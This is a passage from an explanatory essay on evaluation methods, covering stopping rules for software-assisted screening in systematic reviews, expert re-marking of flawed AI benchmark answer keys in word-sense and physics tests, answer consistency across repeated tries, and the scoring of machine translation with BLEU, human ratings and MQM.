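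Wang and colleagues report an error rate of 10.8% across 278,934 decisions on abstracts in 25 reviews. The errors include every abstract that a reader passed and the review later dropped, even if the abstract gave no grounds for rejection, so the rate is not the share of relevant studies that readers missed. Only about 5.5% of the records ended up in the reviews, and at least one of the two readers had accepted each of those. Wrong rejections can therefore account for at most about 2.7% of all decisions, and roughly three-quarters or more of the errors must have been wrong inclusions, which only led to extra reading.

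The final list also leaves out any relevant study that both reviewers rejected. Nobody can count these misses from the reviewers' records, so the pair's measured recall may be too high. If software selects one of these studies, an evaluation against the final list will count it as a false alarm.

### Deciding when to stop

Cohen's measure assumes that reviewers stop exactly when they reach 95% recall. Researchers can find that point in a finished review, but people working on a new one don't know how many relevant studies there are.

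Reviewers often stop screening after a fixed run of irrelevant records, such as 50, but this is weak evidence that no relevant studies remain. If 20 relevant studies remain among 2,000 unread records, a random 50 will contain none of them about 60% of the time. Rankings also tend to produce long gaps between relevant studies, perhaps because the software exhausts one group of similar studies before finding another. *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* (Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues, 2024) cites a simulation in which stopping after 50 irrelevant records gave a recall of 53% or less in the worst 5% of runs. The most common amount of work saved was zero. Some run length would have worked for each review, but reviewers can't know it in advance.

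Another rule is to read a fixed share of the records, say half. Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Me Now, `Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening*, simulated 223 ranked screenings of 81 collections that people had already screened completely. Reaching 99% recall required reading 49% of the records in the median run, but 66% or more in a quarter of the runs. Reading half would have missed that target in almost half of the runs and wasted effort in many others.

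Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, proposed a statistical test instead. Suppose reviewers have found 95 relevant studies and have 2,000 records left to read.

1. They work out how many relevant studies would have to remain for recall to be below 95%. With five left, recall is 95/100, or exactly 95%. With six left, it is 95/101, or 94.1%. So recall is too low only if at least six remain.
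2. They read a random sample of *n* unread records. If six relevant studies remain, the chance that the sample contains none of them is about (1 − *n*/2,000)⁶. For 500 records this is 18%.
3. They keep sampling until the chance falls below 5%, which takes 786 records. If none of the 786 is relevant, they can reject the possibility that recall is below 95%, at the 5% significance level.

If the sample contains a relevant study, the reviewers need a larger sample. They would have to sample about 1,040 records to allow for one relevant study.

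The test uses up much of the saving. In the example with 3,000 records, the reviewers would read 1,786 instead of 1,000, so the unread share falls from 67% to 40%. They would probably have to read even more, because five relevant studies remain and a sample of 786 would miss all five only 8% of the time. Reviewers usually need recall well above 95% before they can show that it is at least 95%.

Small reviews save even less reading. If reviewers have found 19 studies, two more among the 2,000 unread records would put recall below 95%. To rule that out, reviewers would have to read a sample of 1,553 of those records and find no relevant studies.

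Reviewers can also apply the test while reading in ranked order. If the ranking is better than chance, any remaining relevant studies should turn up sooner than in a random sample, which makes the test more cautious. The risk is that the last few relevant studies may be unusual ones that the software ranks at the bottom.

Repke and colleagues applied 15 stopping methods to their ranked runs. Rules that stop after a fixed number of consecutive irrelevant records averaged 34% recall across all the settings tried. Extrapolating from an initial random sample missed a 95% recall target in 51% of runs. Only Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's test never stopped too early. With a 95% target, its average recall was close to 100%, but reviewers still had to read about a third of the records they could have skipped. Müller-Hansen co-wrote both papers, though the code for the comparison is public. Repke and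 colleagues left out collections of fewer than 1,000 records and recommend early stopping only for larger reviews.

Callaghan and colleagues argue that a stopping rule should let reviewers choose a recall target and state how confident they are of having reached it. It should not depend on a setting, such as the length of a run, that nobody can choose well beforehand. They want developers to test each rule on many collections and with several classifiers. A rule that promises 95% confidence should stop too early in no more than 5% of trials. They also say researchers should claim work savings only if their study includes a way of deciding when to stop. This seems right, since in the example researchers would otherwise claim a saving of 67% when reviewers could achieve at most 40%.

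### Whether a missed study changes the result

In a review with 20 relevant studies, a 95% recall target allows one miss. With 19 or fewer it allows none, because 18 out of 19 is 94.7%. The target is looser when people measure recall at the abstract stage. If 300 abstracts justify reading the full paper, reviewers can miss 15 of them. They would have excluded most of the 300 after reading the papers, but the 15 could include studies that belonged in the final review.

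The harm from missing a study depends on how much that study contributes to the pooled result. *Outcome-based Evaluation of Systematic Review Automation* (Kusa, Zuccon and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example of five studies with a pooled risk ratio of 2.65, meaning that the outcome is 2.65 times as common with the treatment as without it. A search that finds only one of the five has a recall of 20%, whichever study it finds. If it finds the study that carries 63% of the weight, the risk ratio is 2.63, so the result hardly changes. If it finds the study with the least weight, the risk ratio is 0.52, which would suggest that the treatment makes the outcome less common.

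Kusa and colleagues removed publications at random from 32 Cochrane reviews with 824 pooled results. Removing one publication per review lowered average recall to 92% and changed 4.6% of the results, counting even tiny changes. About seven results disappeared because no study was left to support them, and only about two of the others changed direction. Removing five per review lowered recall to 63% and changed 24% of the results. The 4.6% figure may understate the effect of missing a study, because several publications can report the same study, and the reviews still had 97% of their studies on average after one removal.

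In *Measuring the impact of screening automation on meta-analyses of diagnostic test accuracy*, Norman, Leeflang and colleagues (2019) tested whether 95% recall is necessary or sufficient. They simulated ranked screening for 48 Cochrane reviews of medical tests and recalculated 400 pooled estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Stopping early with an average recall of 70% gave an average error of 1.3% in the reviews' main estimates, so 95% recall was often unnecessary.

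It was not always sufficient either. The last study that reviewers found could still shift an estimate considerably if there were few others:

| Studies in the pooled estimate | Largest shift from adding the last study |
|---|---|
| 5 or more | 16 percentage points |
| 10 or more | 4 points |
| 20 or more | 2 points |
| 50 or more | 1 point |

Norman and colleagues suggest stopping when new studies barely change the estimate. This addresses the purpose of most reviews more directly than recall does, but only 91 of the 400 estimates became stable enough to meet a two-point limit. Even with a stricter limit, an individual estimate could be off by up to eight points. Many of the estimates were based on too few studies to be reliable even after people had screened everything.

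An incomplete set of studies gives an unbiased estimate only if the missing ones resemble the rest. Kusa and colleagues removed publications at random, whereas software may repeatedly miss studies that use unusual terms or come from a neglected field. Studies missed by human readers can also matter. In three of seven single-reader screenings examined in *Single screening versus conventional double screening*, all three by the same less experienced reader, the missed studies would have substantially changed the pooled findings. Another study of single screening, cited in *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools*, found no change in the conclusions.

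A single recall target doesn't suit every review. A review that averages the results of 50 similar studies can probably miss several without much harm, but one that includes only six studies, or aims to catalogue every study on a subject, can't safely miss any.

### Language models that decide on every record

A language model can screen every abstract from written criteria alone, like the tool that LinkedIn used. Reviewers then don't need to decide when to stop, but nobody has read the records that the model rejected. If the model's selection contains 95 relevant studies and it has rejected 2,000 records, reviewers need to check the same random sample of 786 rejected records and find no relevant studies in it to show that recall is at least 95%.

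Some recent evaluations are too small to settle whether such systems meet the target. *Analysis of article screening and data extraction performance* (2025) tested ISLaR, an AI platform that made its own decision on each of 160 abstracts. Human reviewers had accepted 119 of them, and ISLaR accepted 107 of those, for a recall of 90%. With so few abstracts, the 95% interval is wide, from about 83% to 94%, though all of it is below the target. ISLaR also accepted 17 of the 41 abstracts that the reviewers had rejected, a specificity of 59%. Using it alone would have saved two people less than five hours of reading abstracts and left them 124 papers to read in full instead of 119.

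The human reviewers disagreed about 22 of the abstracts, and a third person settled those. Six of ISLaR's 29 errors were on these disputed abstracts, so borderline cases explain few of its mistakes. ISLaR's miss rate is close to that of Abstrackr, an older screening tool. In simulations for *The semi-automation of title and abstract screening* (2020), relying on Abstrackr's predictions alone missed a median of 11% of the studies included in the final reports, usually more than a single human reader missed.

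*AutoSynthesis* (2026) tested an AI system that carries out a whole review, from the search to the pooled result. The system included five of the seven studies in a published human analysis, a recall of 71%. Its search missed one of the other two, and it couldn't automatically retrieve the full text of the second, so neither miss was an error of judgement in screening. With only seven studies, a single miss would have reduced recall to 86%.

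Recall also depends on how evaluators treat uncertain answers. The models in *Auxiliary uncertainty signals* can answer "include", "exclude" or "maybe", and the paper's recall figure leaves out the records marked "maybe". Suppose there are 20 relevant studies, and a model includes nine, excludes one and marks ten "maybe". Recall by this method is 90%. Across all 20 studies, recall is 95% if people judge the "maybe" records correctly, but 45% if they discard them. A useful evaluation should therefore also report how many records were marked "maybe", since reading them is most of the remaining work.

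### What the guidance allows

Callaghan and colleagues reviewed the main guidance as it stood in 2024. Cochrane's handbook described ranking by software but did not recommend stopping early, and it had no advice on telling a sound stopping rule from a poor one. The Campbell Collaboration, which covers social policy, mentioned ranking only as a way to find relevant papers sooner. PRISMA, the standard checklist for reporting reviews, included details of any automation tools but not the reason reviewers stopped.

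Cochrane is less strict about human readers. According to its guidance, quoted in *Enhancing the quality of systematic reviews and meta-analyses*, two readers are ideal for screening abstracts, but one is acceptable if two are not feasible. Two people must still make the final decision on each full paper. Cochrane thus allows single-reader abstract screening, which found 87% of relevant studies in Gartlehner's trial, but does not recommend early stopping, even with a test that never missed its target in Repke's simulations. These results aren't directly comparable, because the simulations treated the human labels as correct. A single reader who also stopped early could miss relevant studies both by wrongly rejecting some abstracts and by leaving others unread.

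Reviewers have excluded records automatically without clear rules for doing so. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* examined 96 such reviews from Cochrane, Campbell and the journal *Environmental Evidence*. Fifty-seven did not report how they decided when to stop screening, and only seven discussed the biases or limitations of automatic exclusion.

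## Re-marking the answer keys of AI tests

A lawsuit or a systematic review involves too many documents for anyone to check every label. Tests of AI systems are much smaller, often a few hundred or a few thousand questions, but their makers seldom recheck the answer key after publishing it. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, point out that later tests often copy questions from earlier ones, including the mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues showed in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* (2021) that such mistakes can change how models rank.

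A few wrong answers in a test's key hardly matter while systems get a quarter of the questions wrong. But once the best systems score around 95%, many of their remaining "errors" may be errors in the key. For this reason, in 2026 one group of researchers had experts re-mark a test on word meanings, and another group had experts re-mark a physics test.

### Choosing the right sense of a word

Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, studied a task in which a system reads a sentence with one word marked and picks that word's meaning from a list in WordNet, a large electronic dictionary. For a sentence about American companies winning stakes in two of ten auctioned "fields", the answer key gave the meaning as land cleared of trees, but these were oil fields.

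The researchers started from a 4,917-item version of the standard test that another team had corrected in 2022. Having three professional lexicographers review every item would have cost too much, so the researchers used models to select which ones to review. Eight configurations of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered every item, and the 363 items on which at least six of the eight disagreed with the key went to the lexicographers. The lexicographers worked separately. Their software highlighted senses that the key or a model had picked, but they did not know which sense came from which source. If at least two lexicographers chose the same sense, it became the label.

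They changed 211 labels, confirmed 96 and removed 56 items. On 27 of the removed items, at least two lexicographers found that no sense fitted. For example, one sentence expressed a wish that politicians were "mute", but WordNet listed only the sense of being unable to speak because of deafness. On the other 29, each of the three lexicographers gave a different answer.

Philippov and colleagues then scored the same answers from each system against three versions of the key, using the 4,861 items that remained.

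| System | Original key | 2022 key | 2026 key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6% | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 92.1% | 94.9% |
| SANDWiCH | 86.6% | 86.1% | 85.2% |
| ConSeC | 81.8% | 84.2% | 84.9% |
| BEM | 76.6% | 79.3% | 79.7% |

The top three are general-purpose language models, and the bottom three are systems built specifically for this task. SANDWiCH was the best of the six by the original key. It is about ten points behind the language models by the newest key, although the systems' answers are the same. The differences among the top three are too small to rank them.

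Part of the language models' larger gain comes from how the researchers chose the items. GPT-5.5 had disputed nearly every label under review, so changing one could rarely lower its score. The last correction turned 190 of its answers from wrong to right and only five from right to wrong, while ConSeC gained 113 and lost 79. But Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released after the selection, gained 177 and lost 17, so using GPT-5.5 to pick the items doesn't fully explain the language models' advantage. The gains are also evidence against these models having memorised the published key, because a model that repeated memorised labels would have lost points when the labels changed.

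The specialised systems had probably learned some of the answer key's mistakes. They train on SemCor, an older collection of text in which people labelled 226,036 words with WordNet senses. When Philippov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 relabel SemCor, its labels differed from the originals in 21% of cases. Retraining BEM on the new labels, with nothing else changed, raised its score from 77.2% to 83.3% on the full 2022 test and from 77.7% to 81.1% on the original test, which people had labelled without GPT-5.5. Bad training data therefore caused a good part of the shortfall that had seemed to come from BEM's older design.

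### How finely to divide the answers

The three lexicographers chose from the same list of senses, but all three agreed on only 35.5% of the 363 reviewed items. Their kappa was 0.537, which is only moderate agreement. Agreement is presumably higher on the rest of the test, because the reviewed items were ones where a strong model's answer differed from the key.

Much of the disagreement comes from how finely WordNet divides meanings. It has separate senses of "say" for expressing something in words, uttering it aloud and declaring it as an opinion. When a newspaper quotes a scientist, readers often can't tell whether the scientist spoke or wrote the words, and have no reason to care. For "evidence", WordNet separates grounds for belief from the legal means of proving a fact at trial. In a sentence about whether there was evidence that passion had driven a jury, two lexicographers chose grounds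 for belief and one chose the legal sense, and each had a sensible reason.

Philippov and colleagues also grouped WordNet's senses into broader concepts and re-scored the same answers.

| | WordNet senses | Broader concepts |
|---|---|---|
| All three lexicographers agree (363 items) | 35.5% | 63.1% |
| Lexicographers' kappa (363 items) | 0.537 | 0.740 |
| GPT-5.5's accuracy on the 307 reviewed items that remained | 66.1% | 87.0% |
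| GPT-5.5's accuracy on all 4,861 items | 95.6% | 98.7% |

Some of this improvement is automatic, because merging any categories preserves existing matches between answers and can create new ones. To measure this effect, the researchers merged senses at random 1,000 times, keeping the group sizes the same. Random mergers raised the top three models' accuracy on the reviewed items by 9 to 10 points on average, while the real grouping raised it by 19 to 22. The lexicographers' kappa rose by 0.09 with random mergers and 0.20 with the real one. The real grouping therefore removed distinctions that people and models confuse.

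The grouping belongs to a company that makes a dictionary for language learners and employs most of the researchers. Three public groupings also gave improvements, but smaller ones. The top models averaged 78% to 81% on the reviewed items, and the lexicographers' agreement (kappa) was between 0.575 and 0.683.

With WordNet's own senses, the models agreed with the lexicographers somewhat less than the lexicographers agreed with one another (an average kappa of 0.55 against 0.60 on the 307 items). With the broader concepts, both figures were about 0.81. So whether the models have reached expert level depends on how fine a distinction the user needs. A learner's dictionary can do without separate entries for spoken and written "say", but it needs to separate farmland from oil fields, which the broader concepts do.

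### Re-marking six physics tests

Language models had helped settle open questions in mathematics but still scored below 50% on some physics tests, and physicists who used them found the low scores hard to believe. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to examine six tests whose questions have a definite final answer. They mainly studied OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol.

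The reviewers put each case in one of three categories. In a model error, the question and the key are sound and the model's answer is wrong. In a grader error, the model's answer is right but the scoring program rejects it. The reviewers counted a question as faulty if it was ambiguous, lacked a necessary assumption or had a wrong answer in its key, whatever the model had answered.

Grader errors are the easiest to confirm. One question asks for the tension in a rope around three identical balls with a fourth ball resting on top, where each ball has weight P. GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6), and the key had √6·P/18. Multiplying the top and bottom of the first expression by √6 gives the second. The test's scoring program compares how two expressions are written, so it gave the model's answer a score of zero.

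Some errors are just as obvious. One question asked for an electron's time of flight without giving any distance or speed. In another, the key's algebra was correct but its author made a mistake in the final arithmetic. Other errors take an expert to spot. A question about the energy of a magnetic system didn't specify which of two common conventions to use, and they give energies that differ by a factor of four.

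| Test | Questions reviewed | Faulty | Grader error | Model error | Score before (questions) | Score after (questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics part | 98 failed | 86 | 4 | 8 | 47.3% (202) | 78.7% (116) |
| PHYBench | 56 failed | 13 | 40 | 3 | 26.5% (100) | 90.2% (87) |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 failed | 26 | 48 | 0 | 13.0% (100) | 94.6% (74) |
| UGPhysics | 22 failed | 18 | 3 | 1 | 83.0% (100) | 92.1% (82) |
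| CMT-Benchmark | all 50 | 30 | unknown | 2 | 61.0% (50) | 87.2% (49) |
| CritPt | 56 of 70 | 21 | unknown | 5 | 32.3% (70) | 87.5% (54) |

The scores are GPT-5.6-Sol's averages over four attempts, except CritPt's score before the review, which is an average over five. Humanity's Last Exam is a broad collection of expert-level academic questions, including 202 physics questions without pictures. On the first four tests, the reviewers attributed only 12 of the 250 failures they examined to the model.

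Deciding what counted as faulty took judgement. Two reviewers examined 196 of the 250 failures and disagreed on how to categorise 56 of them, and a third review settled the disagreements. On 13 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, one reviewer chose "faulty question" and the other "model error", which is more than the eight model errors in the final count. The reviewers also saw a preliminary assessment written by an AI system, which may have swayed them, much as lawyers expect a document to be irrelevant when they know it comes from the reject pile.

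### Correcting only the disagreements

On the first four tests in the table, the physicists looked only at questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed in a preliminary run. This saves a lot of work, but it can't find cases where a model gets credit for matching a wrong answer in the key.

*Correcting disagreements between noisy human-annotated data and predictions*, from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, simulates the problem using 100 items whose true labels are known. Two simulated raters, each with an 80% chance of being right, label every item, and a third settles their disagreements. One simulated model is slightly better than the raters and another slightly worse. Whenever a model's label differs from the human label, the simulation replaces the human label with the true one.

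| | True recall | Recall against the human labels | Recall after correcting disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better model | 81% | 63% | 81% |
| Worse model | 77% | 63% | 79% |

The uncorrected labels made both models look much worse than they were. Correcting the disagreements brought the better model's recall back to its true value and made the worse model look slightly too good. When another fallible rater made the corrections, the worse model's measured recall was 80%. This is a single run on 100 items, so the exact figures mean little, but for accuracy the direction of the bias is certain:

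accuracy after correcting disagreements = true accuracy + share of items on which the system and the reference make the same mistake

If a system and its reference are each 95% accurate and err independently, they make the same mistake on 0.25% of yes-or-no items. Checking only the items where they disagree misses these mistakes, so the corrected score is 95.25%, which is negligibly too high. But if the system repeats all of the reference's errors and adds as many of its own, the reference is right wherever the two disagree. Checking those items leaves the score at 95%, although the true accuracy is 90%.

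In the physics audits, the set of questions changed as well. In the preliminary run, GPT-5.6-Sol passed 104 of the 202 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, meaning that it gave an acceptable answer at least once in up to five attempts. Nobody checked these 104 for faults. The reviewers dropped 86 of the 98 questions it had failed, so it had already passed 104 of the 116 that remained. Its score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% because there were fewer questions, while the number of accepted answers per attempt went from about 96 of 202 to about 91 of 116.

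Dropping a question that has no right answer is reasonable, but faulty questions that the model passed should be dropped too. CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, suggests that faulty questions that a model passes can be common. Experts reviewed all 50 questions and found 30 faulty. Before the review, GPT-5.6-Sol failed only about 20 questions per attempt, so it must have got credit for at least ten of the faulty ones. Some of that credit was probably deserved, since a badly worded question can still have the right answer in its key. If 20 of the 104 unchecked questions on Humanity's Last Exam were faulty, and the model always passed them, removing them would lower its score from 78.7% to about 74%.

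Checking only the questions on which one model disagrees with the answer key can also distort comparisons with other models. Suppose a test of 100 yes-or-no questions has six wrong labels, and two models each answer 90 questions correctly. On the six questions with wrong labels, model A is right about three and model B about the other three, so both score 90% against the flawed key. An auditor checks every question on which model A disagrees with the key and corrects three labels. Model A rises to 93%. Model B had matched those three wrong labels, so it falls to 87%, six points behind model A, although the two are equally accurate.

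On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6-Sol's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro grew from 6 points to 14 after an audit of GPT-5.6-Sol's failures. Some of the increase may be real, but I wouldn't use these scores to judge how much better one model is than the other.

The results for PHYBench and PRISM-Physics are better supported. Removing 13 questions from PHYBench could have raised the score from 26.5% to 30.5% at most, so nearly 60 points of the increase came from accepting answers that the old program had rejected. Reviewers confirmed by hand that 40 of the 56 failures they examined were correct answers. On UGPhysics, by contrast, removing 18 questions could account for the whole increase.

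CMT-Benchmark gives the cleanest comparison because experts reviewed every question, repaired 29 of the 30 faulty ones instead of dropping them, and used the same grader before and after. The model's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%, which is good evidence that the flawed questions had made it look much less capable than it was, though adding missing assumptions may have made some questions easier.

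Results on CritPt, a test of research-level problems, are harder to interpret. Its official answers are secret, so the reviewers worked out their own. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 reviewed questions in their original wording, compared with the 32.3% reported for all 70. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in evaluation. That seems likely, but without the official answers, outsiders can't tell how much came from the grader and how much from the answer key.

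The word-sense audit kept nearly all its items, so its scores before and after are comparable. But it was also one-sided, because the lexicographers saw only the labels that GPT-5.5 disputed. The other 4,554 labels stayed the same. Five other families of models unanimously disputed only 16 of these, or 0.35%, but models can make the same mistake as the key. In one reviewed item, a climate "negotiation text", the old key and all three leading models took "negotiation" to mean a discussion, while the lexicographers unanimously chose the activity of negotiating. Agreement among models therefore can't show how many unreviewed labels have the same problem.

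A random sample of the unreviewed labels would give an estimate of their error rate. If lexicographers checked 300 of them at random and found none wrong, the error rate among all the unreviewed labels would very probably be below 1%. Checking 300 labels would be less work than the review they already did, which covered 363 items. Philippov and colleagues say they intend to collect such a sample.

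In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) examined twelve tests in Icelandic. Three of them judged random samples of 20 to 250 items per test, regardless of how any model had answered them. They found no valid items among the 250 they read from a test machine-translated from English, and no severely flawed items among 109 from a test that people had translated and adapted. Another test had supposedly been translated by people, but the answer marked correct for one question about countries was the Icelandic word for turkey, the bird. The three judges often disagreed about how serious a flaw was, so the exact proportions of flawed items are uncertain, but they don't depend on which questions a particular model fails.

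### Finding bad labels from the pattern of answers

If experts can't check every question, they can use statistics to choose which ones to check first. Land and Bikel collected the answers of 114 models to 20,986 questions from seven tests. Stronger models should match a correct key more often than weaker ones. If they match it less often, the key is suspect.

Their method uses item response theory, which exam designers developed to measure pupils' ability and the difficulty of questions together. The chance that a model matches the key on a question is

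P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b the question's difficulty, and a how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A very weak model matches the key with probability c, for instance by guessing, and a very strong one with probability d. For each question, Land and Bikel fit the curve twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0. If the curve with d = 0 fits the answers better, models match the key less often as their ability rises, and Land and Bikel add the question to a list for review, ranked by how much better that curve fits.

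The list had 874 questions. Among the top 200, excluding questions with no single best answer, 95% had wrong labels. GPT-5.4 judged the labels by weighing the opinions of several strong models, so "wrong" here mostly means that strong models reject the label. A simpler ranking, by how many of the ten best models disagreed with the key, reached 91.5%, so most of the information comes from strong models' disagreement with the key, and the curve adds a little.

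Over the whole list, 81% of questions had either a wrong label or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the questions not on it. By those figures, the list contained about 700 bad questions and missed roughly 550 among the more than 18,000 others, so it is a good place to start but far from complete. The method also discards questions that all the language models answer the same way, since these contain no information about ability. The list will therefore never include a question whose wrong label matches every model's answer.

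The method can also flag a correct label. If weak models guess at random while strong models all choose the same plausible wrong answer, the pattern looks exactly like a labelling mistake. Land and Bikel therefore treat their list as a queue for human review and do not change labels automatically.

They found that many bad labels came from mechanical rules. Test builders might create a "worse" answer by inserting an error into a good one, or they might make the other answer so short that a reader would sensibly prefer the one with the error. Other mistakes came unchanged from older tests. In one question about business etiquette in Japan, the supposedly better answer stated that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

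A model that agrees with many of the known mistakes in a key may have trained on the test. Land and Bikel looked at six reward models, which developers use to score other models' answers during training. On questions the method had flagged, one matched the key 78% of the time, compared with 38% for the others. That is a reason to inspect its training data, though the model might instead have learned the same crude rules the test builders used.

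### Right once or right every time

Even with a perfect answer key, an average score does not show whether a system fails the same few questions every time or different ones unpredictably. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humanity's First Exam* with questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 questions, grouped into 136 families of four closely related ones.

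Its makers did much of the auditing before publication. They kept a family only if at least three of four people had solved its original question. They then checked the remaining 251 families of simple questions, a step that the makers of many tests never take, and threw out 115 for ambiguous wording, wrong keys or similar faults.

Kelly and colleagues ran each question six times on 18 models. From these runs they calculated how often a model would be right on a single try, and how often it would be right on all 16 tries if it answered each of the four questions in a family four times. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. On the stricter measure they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

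The drop would have been larger if errors had been random. A model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each try would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time. A model that always passed 97% of questions and always failed the rest, with the failures scattered among the families, would pass all four questions in a family 89% of the time. The best models are close to 89%, so most of their errors come from particular questions that they fail repeatedly. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right and half from answers that varied between tries.

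Small differences between models on a single try become large when all 16 answers must be right. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries (91.2% against 97.8%) but 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure (63.0% against 92.4%). A few refusals account for about four of those points. The single-try figure is more relevant when a person reads each answer and can ask again, while the stricter figure matters more for software that runs thousands of times unattended.

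These figures don't show that people are more reliable than the models. People got the original questions right on 90.8% of single tries, less often than the best models did, and nobody measured how consistent people were over 16 tries. They worked without calculators, and Kelly and colleagues attribute all of their wrong answers to slips. Models also fail the exam's questions more often than everyday ones, because its makers kept only questions that at least one of a small group of earlier models had got wrong.

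Models and people often get different questions wrong. Among the candidate questions, people did best on those about pictures and worst on those involving mathematics or language, while the models did worst on pictures. Misreading an image caused 73% of the models' wrong answers. A person checking the answers would have a good chance of noticing the mistakes, at least on the picture questions.

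## Judging machine translation, where many outputs are acceptable

Once physicists have corrected the answer to a physics question, a program can check other answers against it. Translation is harder to score, because even a flawless reference is only one of many good answers. The German sentence "Der Zug hatte zwanzig Minuten Verspätung" has at least three good English versions:

- The train was twenty minutes late.
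- The train was delayed by twenty minutes.
- The train ran twenty minutes behind schedule.

If a sentence has three acceptable translations and the reference contains only one, a program that looks for exact matches will mark the other two wrong. The number of acceptable translations multiplies with every sentence, so hardly any translation of a whole article would match.

### Counting shared words

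The best-known remedy is BLEU, a score that IBM researchers published in 2002. It gives partial credit for words and phrases that an output shares with the reference:

BLEU = brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the output's words that also occur in the reference, p₂ is the share of its two-word sequences that do, and so on up to four words. A repeated word counts at most as many times as it appears in the reference. The brevity penalty is 1 unless the output is shorter than the reference. Without this penalty, a system could score well by translating only the few words it was most likely to get right.

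With "The train was twenty minutes late" as the reference, three other sentences score as follows.

| Output | Words | Pairs | Threes | Fours | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The train was delayed by twenty minutes | 5/7 | 3/6 | 1/5 | 0/4 | 0 |
| The train ran twenty minutes behind schedule | 4/7 | 2/6 | 0/5 | 0/4 | 0 |
| The train was twenty minutes early | 5/6 | 4/5 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 0.76 |

The two correct translations score 0, because a single zero makes the product zero. The third sentence, which has the opposite meaning, scores 0.76.

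Developers normally add up the counts over a whole test set before calculating BLEU, which avoids most of the zeros. Comparisons between systems are then reasonably fair if all the systems depart from the reference's wording about equally often. A system that translates more freely than the others will still score too low, and so will a human translator.

Extra references help only outputs that resemble them. If we add "The train was delayed by twenty minutes" as a reference, that sentence's score rises to a perfect 1. The version with "behind schedule" still scores zero, and the wrong sentence still scores 0.76, because adding a reference doesn't remove its matches with the old one. Each extra reference also means paying another translator.

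### Scales, rankings and the 2018 parity claim

The alternative is to ask people. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) traces how WMT, the field's main annual competition, has done this. In 2006 its participants rated translations on two five-point scales, one for how much of the meaning survived and one for how well the text read. From 2008 to 2016 they ranked competing translations instead. Ranking avoids the problem that one person's 4 is another's 3, but doesn't show whether even the top-ranked translation is usable. In 2017 WMT went back to rating translations, mainly for meaning, on a scale from 0 to 100.

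*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) used a scale of this kind to support its much-publicised claim that a Microsoft system had matched professional translators on WMT's 2017 test. Bilingual crowdworkers rated the translations one sentence at a time, and "parity" meant that their ratings showed no statistically significant difference between the system and the professionals.

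Later that year, Samuel Läubli and colleagues showed the same translations to professional translators, who compared human and machine versions of either single sentences or whole articles.

| What the translators judged | Preferred the machine | No preference | Preferred the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning, single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Meaning, whole articles | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Quality of the English, single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
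| Quality of the English, whole articles | 22% | 29% | 50% |

When professional translators judged single sentences on meaning, the machine's small lead was not statistically significant. When they judged whole articles, they significantly preferred the human version. Some mistakes can't be seen in a single sentence, such as when a system gives a company one name in the first paragraph and a different one in the third. But the translators preferred the English in the human version even when they judged single sentences, so missing context was not the only reason that the first evaluation found no difference.

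Antonio Toral and colleagues found another problem, in the test itself. About half of its "Chinese" sentences were English sentences that a translator had put into Chinese for the test, so the systems were translating them back. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, which makes it easier for a machine to translate. Raters significantly preferred the human translation for sentences first written in Chinese, but showed no significant preference for the others. Professional translators also agreed with one another more than non-experts did, though the difference was small in absolute terms (a kappa of about 0.25 against 0.13).

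These problems don't show that the Microsoft system was poor. A claim of parity rests on failing to find a difference, and noisy raters, missing context and easy source texts all make a difference harder to find. Some parity claims survive better evaluation. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) repeated WMT's 2019 comparisons under stricter conditions and rejected every claim except parity for English to German.

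### Marking errors one by one

A single number from 0 to 100 conceals what the rater objected to. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework from two European research projects, a rater highlights each error and gives it a type, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. Points then follow from fixed weights. Freitag's team used these:

| Error | Points |
|---|---|
| Segment too garbled to mark individual errors | 25 |
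| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Matter of taste ("neutral") | 0 |

Suppose a system translates the German sentence as "The train had twelve minutes of delay", with no full stop. One rater marks "twelve" as a major mistranslation (5), the clumsy phrasing as a minor error (1) and the missing full stop as minor punctuation (0.1), for a total of 6.1. A second rater considers the phrasing a matter of taste and gives 5.1. A third overlooks the full stop and gives 6.0. The segment's score is the average, 5.7, and a system's score is the average over all its segments, with lower scores being better. The sentence about the early train would score 5 and the three good translations 0, so MQM avoids BLEU's error.

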